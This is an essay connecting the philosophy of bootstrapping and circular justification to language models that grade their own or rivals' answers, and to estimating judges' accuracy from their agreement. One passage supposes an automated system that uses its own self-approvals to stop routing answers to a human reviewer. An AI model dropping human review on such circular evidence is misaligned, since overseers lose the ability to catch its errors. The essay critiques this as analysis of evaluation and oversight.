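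Barnett's principle would lead to the regress that makes all knowledge impossible if it applied to everything a person relies on. He suggests that a person's own faculties are different from external sources. She may be justified in using her memory or reasoning without first establishing that it is reliable, and if she is, he sees nothing further wrong with using it to investigate its own reliability.

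### Could the justification come before the looking?

Cohen's 2010 paper offers another way out of the regress. He agrees that people need justification for trusting perception before perception can justify their beliefs, but argues that they have this justification without relying on perception.

Cohen's argument relies on reasoning from a supposition. Say his son asks what they will do if it rains. Cohen knows that they will go either to the picnic or to the movies, and that rain would cancel the picnic. He supposes that it rains, infers that the picnic is off, and answers that if it rains, they will go to the movies. He can reason this way even on a sunny day. Cohen thinks this also works with rules that have exceptions, such as the rule that lets someone infer that a particular pit bull is dangerous from the fact that most pit bulls are.

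Cohen argues that someone who sees a card that looks red and concludes that it is red is using a rule of this kind. Before looking at the card, he can suppose that it looks red, infer by the rule that it is red, and conclude that *if* it looks red, it is red. He can do the same for every other colour, so he is already justified in believing that the card's real colour will match its apparent colour. When he looks, he learns the card's colour but nothing more about his eyes. Cohen concludes that no step in the bootstrapping argument is a mistake, but that the argument can't add to the justification he had before he began, which is why it feels like "spinning one's wheels".

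This does not help Roxanne. Nobody would say that a gauge's reading "full" is in itself a reason to think that a tank is full, so she has no rule to reason with. A reliabilist could say that inferring a full tank from the reading is a good rule because the gauge is in fact reliable, but then Roxanne would have been justified in trusting the gauge before she had ever read it. Cohen finds the reliabilist's account of good reasoning highly implausible.

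His proposal has its own odd consequence. On his view, we can be justified, without any experience, in believing that things are the colours they look, even though this is not a necessary truth. He admits that this resembles pulling a rabbit out of a hat, but thinks that anyone who accepts rules with exceptions must accept it.

Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, objects that Cohen has misunderstood what justifies perceptual beliefs. A person is justified in believing that a card is red because she has the experience of it looking red. If she only supposes that it looks red, she isn't having that experience, so nothing justifies her in concluding that it is red. In an ordinary logical proof, she can see that the next line follows from the supposition. But "the card is red" doesn't follow from "the card looks red" unless she already knows that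 looking red and being red go together.

He makes the point with an example from Descartes, who held that whatever a person clearly and distinctly perceives is certain. An atheist can therefore be certain of a theorem while the proof is clear in his mind. The next day he only remembers having perceived it clearly, and Descartes thought that he then needed to know that whatever he clearly perceives is true, which the atheist had not established. If Cohen were right, the atheist could quickly establish this principle by supposing that he clearly perceives something, inferring that it is true, and then generalizing. Descartes would surely have rejected this argument.

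Van Cleve's objection is decisive if experiences justify beliefs directly. Cohen denies that they do. When a friend who can't see the table asks Cohen why he thinks it is red, he replies that it looks red, and he thinks that fact was his reason all along. The disagreement is therefore about whether perception supplies reasons that someone can also use in hypothetical reasoning.

### When might circular support be acceptable?

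Van Cleve accepts some bootstrapping because he sees scepticism as the alternative. *Frictional Coherentism* (Wright 2011) discusses Ernest Sosa's version of the same dilemma, which covers memory as well as perception. In his 2015 paper, Van Cleve adds an argument from what justification depends on. If two beliefs have the same content, causes and accompanying experiences, it seems that either both are justified or neither is. If so, some set of ordinary facts must be enough to justify a belief. But on a theory that says nothing can justify a belief unless the believer is *already* justified in trusting it, no set of ordinary facts ever seems to be enough. Van Cleve allows that a coherence theory might avoid this problem by holding that the belief and the trust become justified together.

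Steup (2013), in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, argues that nobody can defend the reliability of memory without using memory. The same problem affects everyday claims. A driver who says her car is reliable because it has started every morning this year is relying on her memory of those mornings. Steup argues that if all circularity were vicious, the driver could not make a good case that her car is reliable.

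Steup therefore separates harmful bootstrapping from harmless bootstrapping. It is foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm that crystal balls are reliable, and dogmatic to believe that a witness is reliable solely because he says so. But Steup thinks that when a witness has given a rich body of testimony, a critical listener can use it to judge how reliable he is. Suppose a witness describes an entire evening, including when he left work, which bus he took, who was at the bar and what was on television. He has had many chances to contradict himself or say something absurd, so if he never does, that is some evidence that he is reliable. But a careful liar's story would also be consistent, as the reversed colours in Cohen's example would be, so checking for consistency is better at catching careless witnesses than at confirming honest ones.

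As Melchior describes Michael Bergmann's view, bootstrapping is harmful if someone is questioning the source or should be, and harmless otherwise. Peter Markie argues that it merely seems defective because it begs the question against an opponent, and that it can still provide knowledge. Cohen replies that it fails to persuade even someone reasoning alone.

Melchior explains why both reactions are natural. A person who doubts a source usually suspends judgement about what it reports, so she lacks the premises that bootstrapping needs. Children, by contrast, form beliefs about the world in their first year, but they develop the understanding needed for explicit beliefs about their own senses at around four. By then they have many beliefs that came through their senses, and they rely on these when they conclude that their senses work. This explains how people come to trust their senses, but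 it does not by itself show that they are justified in doing so. *Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup, 2012) examines recent attempts to accept knowledge gained by bootstrapping and finds them inadequate.

Even if these defences succeed for perception and memory, they do little to help Roxanne, because she could check her gauge independently, for example with a dipstick.

### Who is the better judge?

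The same mistake can occur between two people. In "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007), Adam Elga considers two friends who judge the same long series of cases and start out regarding each other as equally good judges. Suppose they watch close horse races without seeing the official results, and disagree about 20 of the races. One friend goes back over those 20 and decides who was right in each by relying on her own view of the finish. She counts herself right and her friend wrong all 20 times, and concludes that she is the better judge.

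Her friend could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. Elga uses the case against views that allow people to favour their own side when they disagree with an equal. If she is allowed to give each of her own verdicts even a 70% chance of being right, she can expect to have been right in 14 of the 20 disagreements, and that would be evidence that she is the better judge. Elga thinks it absurd that she could learn this just by disagreeing with someone. He concludes that she should give the two opinions equal weight until evidence other than her own judgement, such as photographs of the finish, favours one of them.

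David Christensen states the underlying requirement as a principle he calls Independence. When someone is deciding how much another person's opinion should change her own, she should assess that person's reliability on the question without relying on the reasoning behind her own opinion. She may still dismiss a ridiculous answer. If a friend splitting a restaurant bill says one person's share is more than the total, she can reject his figure because no share can exceed the whole, without assuming that her own division was correct.

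Thomas Kelly and other critics think that Independence requires people to ignore too much. Kelly argues that if one friend assessed the evidence well and the other badly, the quality of those assessments should affect what each should now believe. But someone who has reasoned badly will often be just as sure that she reasoned well.

### Two tests for a check

Most of these views support asking two questions about any attempt to check a source.

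*Could the check have come out against the source?* An unreliable source must have been noticeably more likely than a reliable one to produce an unfavourable result; it isn't enough that such a result was imaginable. The dipstick check meets this condition, since a random needle would disagree with the dipstick four times out of five. Roxanne's log does not, because she would have recorded a match in every case.

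*Is the standard of comparison independent of the source?* The dipstick passes this test too, because its mark does not depend on the needle. Roxanne's log fails, because she takes the fuel level from the same gauge reading she compares it with.

A check can pass one test and fail the other. An islander who is a fool might answer no when asked whether he is a knight, so his answer could count against him, but the check relies only on his own word. Roxanne could check her gauge against a dipstick but dismiss every mismatch as her own mistake in using the dipstick. The dipstick would be an independent standard, but the gauge could never fail the check.

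Vogel would question the first test, given his example of consciousness. Van Cleve would not make it a condition of all knowledge, and Melchior requires sensitivity only for checking. Crispin Wright goes further about perception and similar basic processes. He holds that people are entitled to trust them without evidence that they are reliable, so no check is needed. Barnett would object that passing is not enough, because Raymond was wrong to believe the islander's reply even though it could have been unfavourable.

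The second test has more opponents. Van Cleve and Steup reject it as a general requirement because nobody can check memory or perception without relying on any of their faculties. Bergmann would waive it when a source is not in question, and Kelly rejects the version Christensen applies to disagreements. Douven and Kelp want restrictions weaker than a complete ban on reasoning from a source's outputs to its reliability. Barnett would exempt a person's own faculties, but not gas gauges or what other people say.

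## Does a model that grades its own answers reason as Roxanne does?

The developer with 850 approvals out of 1,000 has a log much like Roxanne's. How similar the two cases are depends on how the grader works. The simplest grader answers each question again and approves the original answer if the two match.

| Roxanne and her gauge | The developer and the model |
|---|---|
| The gauge reads "full". | The model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. |
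| Roxanne believes that the tank is full, because the gauge reads "full". | The grader takes "Sydney" to be the right answer, because the same model produces it again. |
| She notes that the reading matches the fuel level. | The grader approves the answer. |
| She does this for ten days and finds no errors. | The grader does this for 1,000 questions. |
| She concludes that the gauge is reliable. | The developer concludes that the model is reliable. |

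If the software always picks the most probable next word, the same question always produces the same answer. The grader then approves all 1,000 answers, however many are wrong, and the case matches Roxanne's exactly.

People do use graders like this. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, describe one as an example of how to turn a model into an evaluator. The evaluator picks a yes-or-no question, gets an answer from the model under test, and accepts it if the evaluating model gives the same one. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of biases in LLM judges, includes a prompt that tells the judge to solve the question step by step and then compare two assistants' answers with its own.

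If the software picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, the grader will sometimes disagree with the original answer, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. Suppose the model answers "Sydney" 90% of the time and "Canberra" 10% of the time. The grader will approve "Sydney" nine times in ten and "Canberra" one time in ten, so on this question its approval is a sign that the answer is wrong. Consistent verdicts can also be inaccurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with human ratings.

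Barnett's objection to faulting only Roxanne's last step also applies to the developer if she trusts the approvals without drawing any conclusion about the model. He supports the objection with a principle he calls Existence: whatever evidence a person has, she can justifiably take at least one attitude to any claim, whether belief, disbelief or suspended judgement. If trusting the approvals rules out both disbelieving that the model judges well and suspending judgement about it, the developer must be justified in believing it.

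### How self-grading differs from reading a gauge

Most graders assess a proposed answer instead of answering the question again, and they often reject answers that the same model produced. In *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025), when the small model Gemma-2-2B had to complete "Olives are a kind of", its most probable next word was "fruit", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

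They measured this inconsistency by giving the model many pairs of words, such as "poodle" and "mammal". For each pair, they compared how readily the model produced the second word with how strongly it answered "yes" when asked whether the pair was correct. The correlation between the two scores was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement, but it was only 0.55 among correct pairs and 0.45 among incorrect ones. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from the model's ability to tell correct pairs from incorrect ones in both tasks.

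Self-grading is therefore rarely a no-lose investigation in Titelbaum's strict sense, because the developer doesn't know in advance that the grader will approve everything. But rejections are informative only if the grader is more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones. Olives are fruit, so Gemma rejected a correct answer. A grader that rejected 15% of answers at random would also have given the developer about 150 rejections, and she would have learned nothing from them.

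Removing the inconsistency doesn't solve this problem. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma to rank answers in the same order when grading them as when producing them. On word categories, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.76 to 0.94, but the chance that the grader scored a random correct pair above a random incorrect one fell from 97% to 93.5%. On a test of synonyms, the same training made the grader slightly better at telling correct pairs from incorrect ones.

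A second difference is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 × 97 with one multiplication. A model that often fails to find the factors might still check them reliably. For many factual questions, though, checking is no easier. To judge whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, a grader with no other information needs the same fact as the answerer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that a judge can agree well with human annotators overall and still struggle on questions it couldn't answer itself.

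The grader may also have information that the answerer lacked, such as a worked solution. Krumdick and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with human annotators more when given higher-quality reference answers than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given machine-written ones. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models given a reference answer could judge accurately even on questions they had first got wrong. An independent reference answer serves as the dipstick, but if the same model wrote the reference, the developer is still comparing the gauge with itself.

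Rubrics and tools need the same scrutiny. A rubric that requires the answer to name Canberra gives the grader the missing fact, but one that requires a "factually accurate" answer leaves the grader to supply it. Running a program can show that it crashes, whatever the model predicted. But if the model misunderstood the task and also wrote the tests, the program may pass because the tests contain the same misunderstanding.

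### Who makes the mistake?

In Vogel's case, the mistake is Roxanne's, and her gas gauge has no beliefs. When a model grades its own answers, the developer makes the mistake by treating 850 approvals as 850 successes and concluding that the model is reliable. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, points out that conflicting outputs under two different prompts are not enough to show that a model has conflicting beliefs. But whether the model believes anything makes no difference to how well the approvals support the developer's conclusion.

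The developer can avoid this mistake by reporting that the model approved 850 of its own answers and that nobody has checked them. If a manager then concludes that 85% of the answers are correct, the mistake is his. But if she writes that the system "verified 850 answers as correct", he may reasonably assume that someone used an answer key, and his false impression is then due to her mistake.

Software can also act on the same conclusion without a person drawing it. Suppose an automated system records its model's approvals, generates the sentence "My answers have been reliable so far", and stops sending answers to a human reviewer. Philosophers may disagree about whether the system has reasoned, but its record is no better evidence of reliability than the developer's, and whoever let it skip the review on that basis relied on bootstrapping.

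A developer could skip the log and ask the model whether it is reliable. If she believes a positive answer, she is relying on self-verification, as Raymond did. The answer may reflect only how a company trained the model to describe itself. A model trained to describe itself modestly might answer that it makes mistakes, even on a test where it makes none.

An approval differs from self-praise, although the two can look alike. "The answer 'Canberra' is correct" amounts to saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so a developer who trusts the approval without checking an atlas is in Roxanne's position, not Raymond's.

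### A proof that self-licensing is inevitable?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that circular justification is unavoidable in the dominant design for AI agents. These agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools, such as a database search. Some tools are themselves language models with instructions such as "assess the risk of this task". The agent can record these models' judgments as if they were observations. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering. In one of their examples, a tool returns a model's guess that a patient has pneumonia, with a confidence of 0.65, and the system states the diagnosis as a fact.

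Their "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing" rests on three assumptions about the software:

1. It treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as the same type of proposition and uses them interchangeably.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, regardless of what kind of tool produced it.
3. It gives each proposition a status, which determines whether the agent may assert it outright, assert it conditionally or not assert it, and propositions from language models can influence that status.

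In the proof sketch, the agent's model produces a proposition p₁, for example that task X should come first. A tool passes p₁ to another model, which returns p₂, the proposition that the analysis is correct. The software accepts p₂ as an observation and uses it to decide the status of p₁. Since p₁ and p₂ are the same type of proposition, Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that the "same epistemic process" produced both, and that the justification is circular.

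The theorem's conclusion is partly built into its assumptions, because accepting every model's opinion as an observation is already the mistake that the theorem is supposed to reveal. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that the theorem follows directly from its premises and that agents with a different design can avoid the problem.

The proof also has a gap, because two propositions can be of the same type without coming from the same process. Statements by two witnesses are both testimony, but one can support the other if the witnesses saw an accident from different corners. In the paper's sample code, the agent and the expert tool are different models, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.2. They may well share many errors, but we can find out only by comparing their answers with the truth.

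More seriously for the developer, Romanchuk and Bondar say that calibrating the evaluator can't help. They class language models as "generators", whose outputs always have weak support however good the model is. This seems wrong if someone has measured the grader's error rates. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, uses Qwen3-32B to grade answers. To check the grader, at least two people labelled each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, and its verdict matched the human label in 92.67% of cases. That is good evidence that the grader's verdicts on similar answers are usually correct.

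Romanchuk and Bondar's definitions seem to allow for this. Under them, an inference can strengthen the case for a proposition if it adds new observations or an externally validated rule. The 300 human labels are new observations, and they support a rule about how often this grader is right. Romanchuk and Bondar's only examples of validated rules are mathematical derivations, verified algorithms and domain axioms. But they also accept sensor readings as observations, and sensors, like this grader, have to be calibrated.

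Measured error rates would let the developer estimate how many of her 1,000 answers are correct, given the grader's 850 approvals. Suppose people check a sample and find that the grader approves 95% of correct answers and 35% of wrong ones. If those rates hold for all 1,000 answers, about 833 are correct, because 95% of 833 plus 35% of 167 is roughly 850. If the grader instead approves 75% of wrong answers, only 500 are correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates in this way as part of a statistical estimate. The rates may differ for other kinds of questions, so the developer would need a sample that resembled her 1,000 answers.

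Romanchuk and Bondar's practical advice is sensible even if the theorem proves less than its name suggests. They recommend that software label each tool as one that observes the world, computes something from existing observations or generates propositions, and never record generated propositions as observations. An agent's records would then show that a model had approved an answer, instead of marking the answer as "validated". But the label "generator" would not distinguish a tested grader from an untested one.

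### Why should the evaluator learn from different examples?

Murty and colleagues object to self-evaluation for another reason. They start from pseudorandomness, an idea in computer science. A coin toss is random enough for someone who just watches it, but perhaps not for someone with sensors and a very fast computer. Similarly, they argue, a claim that a model has some capability is meaningful only relative to an evaluator that tries to tell the model's answers from correct ones.

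In their framework, an evaluator questions a hidden respondent, which is either the model or a source of correct answers, and then accepts or rejects it. The evaluator's ability to tell them apart is the difference between two probabilities:

|Pr(evaluator accepts the model) − Pr(evaluator accepts the correct source)|

The model does well if the grader accepts its answers about as often as it accepts correct answers. One grader answers the question again and compares the two answers. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, this grader accepts every answer the model gives. It accepts a correct answer only if the model would have given that answer too, so if each question has one correct answer, the grader accepts correct answers at a rate equal to the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the difference between the two rates is 30 percentage points.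 The developer can't calculate this difference because she has tested the grader only on the model's answers and never on answers known to be correct.

Murty and colleagues also require the model and the evaluator to learn from independent samples of the capability, which makes them less likely to have the same gaps. Suppose a model learns about capitals from examples such as Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, each the largest city in its country. It may wrongly infer that capitals are always the largest cities and answer "Sydney" for Australia. An evaluator derived from that model will have the same misconception. One that learned from a separate sample might have come across Ankara or Brasília, neither of which is its country's largest city, and would be less likely to approve the answer.

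Training the evaluator on separate examples doesn't remove every shared error. Two models that use the same learning method may still generalise badly in the same way. The framework also assumes that the examples are correct, but two models trained on separate parts of the internet could both learn a common misconception. Murty and colleagues leave for future work the question of how many examples the evaluator would need compared with the model.

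Their requirement also seems stricter than the developer needs. A grader derived from the model can still provide evidence if people measure its error rates against independent labels, because the independent information then comes from testing the grader instead of training it. Murty and colleagues accept that self-evaluation can be useful for other purposes, such as assisting human evaluators. They deny only that an evaluator derived directly from a model can support a claim about that model's intelligence.

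### What if the model ranks its rivals?

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) notes that developers also use language models to rank other models by their competence at a task. If the judge relies on its own answers, it marks any answer that differs from them as wrong, just as the friend decided every disputed horse race in her own favour.

Suppose a judge would answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and marks another model's answer as correct only if it matches the judge's own. Model A correctly answers 630 of the 700 questions the judge gets right and 270 of the 300 it gets wrong, for a total of 900. Model B, which is closely related to the judge, answers 700 correctly and repeats 250 of the judge's 300 mistakes.

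B gives the same answer as the judge on 900 questions, 650 right and 250 wrong, so it scores 90%. A gives the same answer as the judge on the 630 questions that both get right, and on at most 30 that both get wrong, so it scores between 63% and 66%. The judge therefore ranks the worse model far above the better one, and would give itself 100%. Yet among the questions where A and the judge disagree, A is right and the judge wrong on 270, while the judge is right and A wrong on only 70.

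Elga adds that, in the horse-race case, comparing verdicts gives a friend no evidence that she is the better judge, even if she is. Likewise, if the judge model were the most accurate of the three, it would still give itself 100%, and that score would be no evidence of its accuracy.

Elga does allow people to favour their own verdicts if they have an independent reason. Someone who knows that her friend can't think clearly in hot weather, but that she can, may expect to be right when they disagree on a hot day. A developer could similarly give more weight to a judge that had scored 95% on a comparable test with an answer key while its rivals scored 70%. Her reason would come from the answer key, and she would still expect the judge to be wrong in some of the disagreements.

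Real judges are usually less extreme than this one, but their scores show the same bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between judges' scores and the judged models' similarity to the judge. Some relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, even for the best judges. More accurate models also received higher scores, and this effect was stronger for more capable judges. The scores therefore contain some information about quality, but a developer who has only the scores can't tell how much of a model's lead comes from its resemblance to the judge.

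She could estimate the bias by having people label some of the answers, then correct the rest of the scores. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. If measuring a new model's accuracy takes 1,000 human labels without a judge, it takes at least 500 with such a judge. The limit also applies to a model that grades itself by answering each question again, since it is exactly as accurate as the model it is grading.

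## How much evidence is a model's agreement with itself?

The developer's 850 approvals out of 1,000 depend on three numbers that she hasn't measured. Let *a* be the answerer's accuracy, *t* the grader's hit rate and *f* its false-approval rate. Correct answers make up a share *a* of the total, and the grader approves a share *t* of them. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and it approves a share *f* of those. The self-approval rate, *q*, is therefore:

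*q* = *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*

Models with very different accuracy can have the same *q*. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and another 50%, and each approves 95% of its correct answers, but the weaker model approves far more of its wrong ones.

| | 80% model | 50% model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, *a* | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Hit rate, *t* | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False-approval rate, *f* | 0.45 | 0.75 |
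| Correct answers approved, per 1,000 | 760 | 475 |
| Wrong answers approved, per 1,000 | 90 | 375 |
| Total approved | 850 | 850 |
| Share of approved answers that are correct | 89% | 56% |

The developer sees only the total. If she has the 80% model, she can put some trust in an approval. If she has the 50% model, an approved answer is barely more likely to be right than one she picks without looking at the grades.

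The formula still applies if the model repeats its answering mistakes when it grades. Repeating them makes it approve more wrong answers, which raises *f*.

Since *q* is a weighted average of *t* and *f*, it lies between them. If the developer assumes that the grader approves correct answers at least as often as wrong ones, she can infer that *t* is at least about 0.85 and *f* at most about 0.85. This doesn't narrow down *a*, because every accuracy from 0 to 1 is compatible with 850 approvals for some values of *t* and *f*.

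The total can be evidence against some combinations of accuracy and false-approval rate. If the 80% model had a false-approval rate of 0.05 instead of 0.45, it would approve only about 770 of its answers, so 850 approvals would be strong evidence that the developer doesn't have that model. But that model is the better grader and has the lower self-approval rate, so a high rate isn't good news in itself. The total also can't help her choose between the two models in the table, because she should expect 850 approvals from either. If she thought them equally likely before the test, she should still think so afterwards.

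### What is one approval worth?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. For an approval, the hypotheses are that the answer is correct and that it is wrong, so the ratio is *t*/*f*. Multiplying the odds that the answer was correct before the approval by this ratio gives the odds after it.

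For the 80% model, the odds start at 4 to 1 and the ratio is 0.95/0.45, or about 2.1. An approval raises the odds to about 8.4 to 1, which is the 89% in the table. For the 50% model, the odds start even and the ratio is about 1.27, so an approval raises them only to about 1.27 to 1, or 56%.

Roxanne is the limiting case. She would mark a reading correct whether it was right or wrong, so *t* and *f* are both 1, the ratio is 1, and her approval doesn't change the odds. A grader that rejects 15% of answers at random also has a ratio of 1, since *t* and *f* are both 0.85. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same equation in *Noisy but Valid*, written for failures instead of successes, to test whether a model's failure rate is acceptably low. They exclude judges whose two rates are equal, because their verdicts carry no information.

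How much a developer gains by collecting more approvals depends on whether the errors behind them are independent. If the 80% model approved an answer three times and its errors were independent, each approval would multiply the odds by 2.1, and the answer would be about 97% likely to be correct. If the second and third verdicts always repeated the first, they would add nothing, and the probability would stay at the 89% given by one approval. Independence also matters when the extra verdicts come from other models.

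### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose that three language models each judge the same 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect. The developer has no answer key, but she can count how often each pair of judges gives the same verdict. If each judge is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, two judges are both right with probability *p*² and both wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². They give the same verdict in either case. If every pair matches on 82% of the answers, then:

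*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.82

This simplifies to *p*² − *p* + 0.09 = 0, so the judges' shared accuracy, *p*, is either 90% or 10%. If the developer can rule out 10%, she has measured their accuracy without checking any answers.

A third judge allows her to do this even if the judges are not equally accurate. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from a rule that holds whether or not the errors are independent:

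*m*₁₂ = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂

Here *m*₁₂ is the share of questions on which judges 1 and 2 match, *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates, and *e*₁₂ is the share of questions that both get wrong. If the errors are independent, *e*₁₂ is simply *e*₁ times *e*₂, and the rule becomes:

2*m*₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂)

Three judges form three pairs, so there are three such equations for the three unknown error rates. Say judges 1 and 2 match on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2*e*₁)² = 0.64, so *e*₁ is either 0.1 or 0.9. Taking the first value, judge 1 is right 90% of the time, and the same steps give 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

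Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same match rates. Platanios and colleagues exclude that solution by assuming every judge does better than chance. That assumption is usually reasonable, but match rates can't confirm it, and it may fail on questions built around common misconceptions, as it did for TinyLlama.

The idea goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), who showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate individual observers' error rates from medical records when nobody knows a patient's true response. The EM algorithm starts with provisional guesses about the true responses and uses them to estimate how often each observer errs. It then uses those error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Later methods solve the problem more directly. For instance, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger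 (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use how the classifiers' predictions vary together.

### What if the judges share their errors?

Suppose all three judges are right on the same 600 questions and give the same wrong verdict on the other 400. They always agree, so the developer's equation becomes *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 1, whose solutions are 1 and 0. If she assumes the judges do better than chance, she will conclude that they are perfect, although they are wrong 40% of the time. The rule from Platanios and colleagues is still correct, since 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1. Her mistake was to replace *e*₁₂, which is 0.4, with 0.4 × 0.4.

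Language models can share errors for many reasons. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that they often have training data, model families and post-training in common, whereas methods like Dawid and Skene's assume that judges' verdicts are independent given the right answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were all wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

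Sharing can also be partial, in which case the match rates may not look suspicious. The 82% match rate that suggested 90% accuracy fits the following two sets of judges equally well.

| Verdicts on 1,000 questions | Independent errors, each judge 90% accurate | Partly shared errors, each judge 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree and are right | 729 | 529 |
| All three agree and are wrong | 1 | 201 |
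| One dissents and is wrong | 243 | 243 |
| One dissents and is right | 27 | 27 |

In both columns, the judges are unanimous on 730 questions, and if each judge dissents equally often, every pair agrees on 820. The second column differs from the first only in that the correct verdict is reversed on 200 of the questions the judges had unanimously got right. The judges' verdicts are unchanged, so the developer's records are the same in both cases, and she would need an answer key to find out which column describes her judges.

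Agreement alone can't establish that two judges err independently, because that depends on how often both are wrong, and the developer can't count those cases without knowing which verdicts are wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) therefore includes explanations both with and without correlated errors among the evaluations logically consistent with a set of verdicts.

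Agreement rates can sometimes show that judges' errors are not independent. Suppose judge 1 matches each of the other two on 90% of questions, and they match each other on 80%. The equations for independent errors would make judge 1 right about 102% of the time, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) proposes a stricter test. A judge's accuracy on a finite set of questions must be a ratio of two whole numbers, so if the solution contains a square root that doesn't simplify to such a ratio, the errors on those questions can't have been exactly independent. This test is too strict for most purposes, because even unrelated errors will coincide slightly more or less often than expected in any particular sample. Judges can also pass both tests without having independent errors, as the 70% judges in the table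 do.

### How badly can the estimates go wrong?

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, examined three tests for hearing impairment given to 666 subjects whose true diagnoses were known. Each pair of tests agreed on between 68% and 72% of the subjects. Pepe and Janes first made their estimates from the test results alone, assuming that the tests' errors were independent. They then compared these estimates with the true diagnoses.

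The estimates were much too favourable. The first test appeared to detect 84% of impaired subjects and to give a false positive for 13% of the others, but the true figures were 66% and 40%. A positive result therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, whereas the estimates implied about 6.5. The method gave the 207 subjects who tested positive on all three tests a 99% probability of impairment, but only 63% of them were impaired.

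They could not have detected the problem from the test results. Three tests with two outcomes each can produce eight patterns of results. Because the shares of the eight patterns must add up to 1, they supply only seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: the share of subjects with the condition, and a hit rate and a false-positive rate for each test. Estimating these unknowns uses all seven numbers, leaving none to check the assumption of independence. Pepe and Janes write that the validity of this assumption "cannot be determined at all from the data".

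Adding judges is of limited help. A fourth judge produces more patterns of agreement, so a statistician can try models in which errors are related. But errors can be related in many ways, and the statisticians Dodd and Albert showed in 2004 that it is generally almost impossible to tell the competing models apart, according to a summary by NIH, the US medical research agency. They later found that knowing the true diagnosis in a small percentage of cases largely removes the problem.

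Platanios and colleagues had more success with a different assumption. They tested their methods on a system that uses four classifiers to sort noun phrases into categories such as rivers and birds. Each classifier uses different clues, such as a phrase's spelling or the verbs that appear near it, and the system's designers had tried to make the classifiers' errors independent. When Platanios and colleagues assumed full independence for three of the classifiers, their estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible. When they used all four and looked for the solution with the least dependence between errors, the estimates were off by 0.5 points on average. On a harder task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, the estimates were off by an average of 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight. Estimates from agreement can therefore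 be very good, but Platanios and colleagues knew which ones were good because they had labels for both tasks.

Recent studies of language models give mixed evidence on whether agreement indicates accuracy. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had three models infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models were almost always more accurate in the settings where they agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why students had struggled in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.76 and 0.78 with one another but only between 0.52 and 0.60 with the human consensus. A developer with a new task and no labels can't assume that the task is more like the first study's than the second's.

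### Can disagreement measure error?

A result from Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, seems more promising. They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design on the same pictures, varying only something random, such as the network's starting values or the order of the pictures. They then counted how often the two networks labelled new pictures differently. If each network is wrong on 10% of the new pictures, the two could disagree on anywhere from 0%, if they make identical errors, to 20%, if their errors never overlap. Jiang and colleagues found that the disagreement rate was usually close to the error rate.

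In one experiment, 100 networks were trained on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. When only the starting values differed, the networks were wrong on 33.7% of test pictures on average, and pairs disagreed on 30.7%. When the networks learned from different pictures, they were wrong on 34.1% on average, and pairs disagreed on 35.4%.

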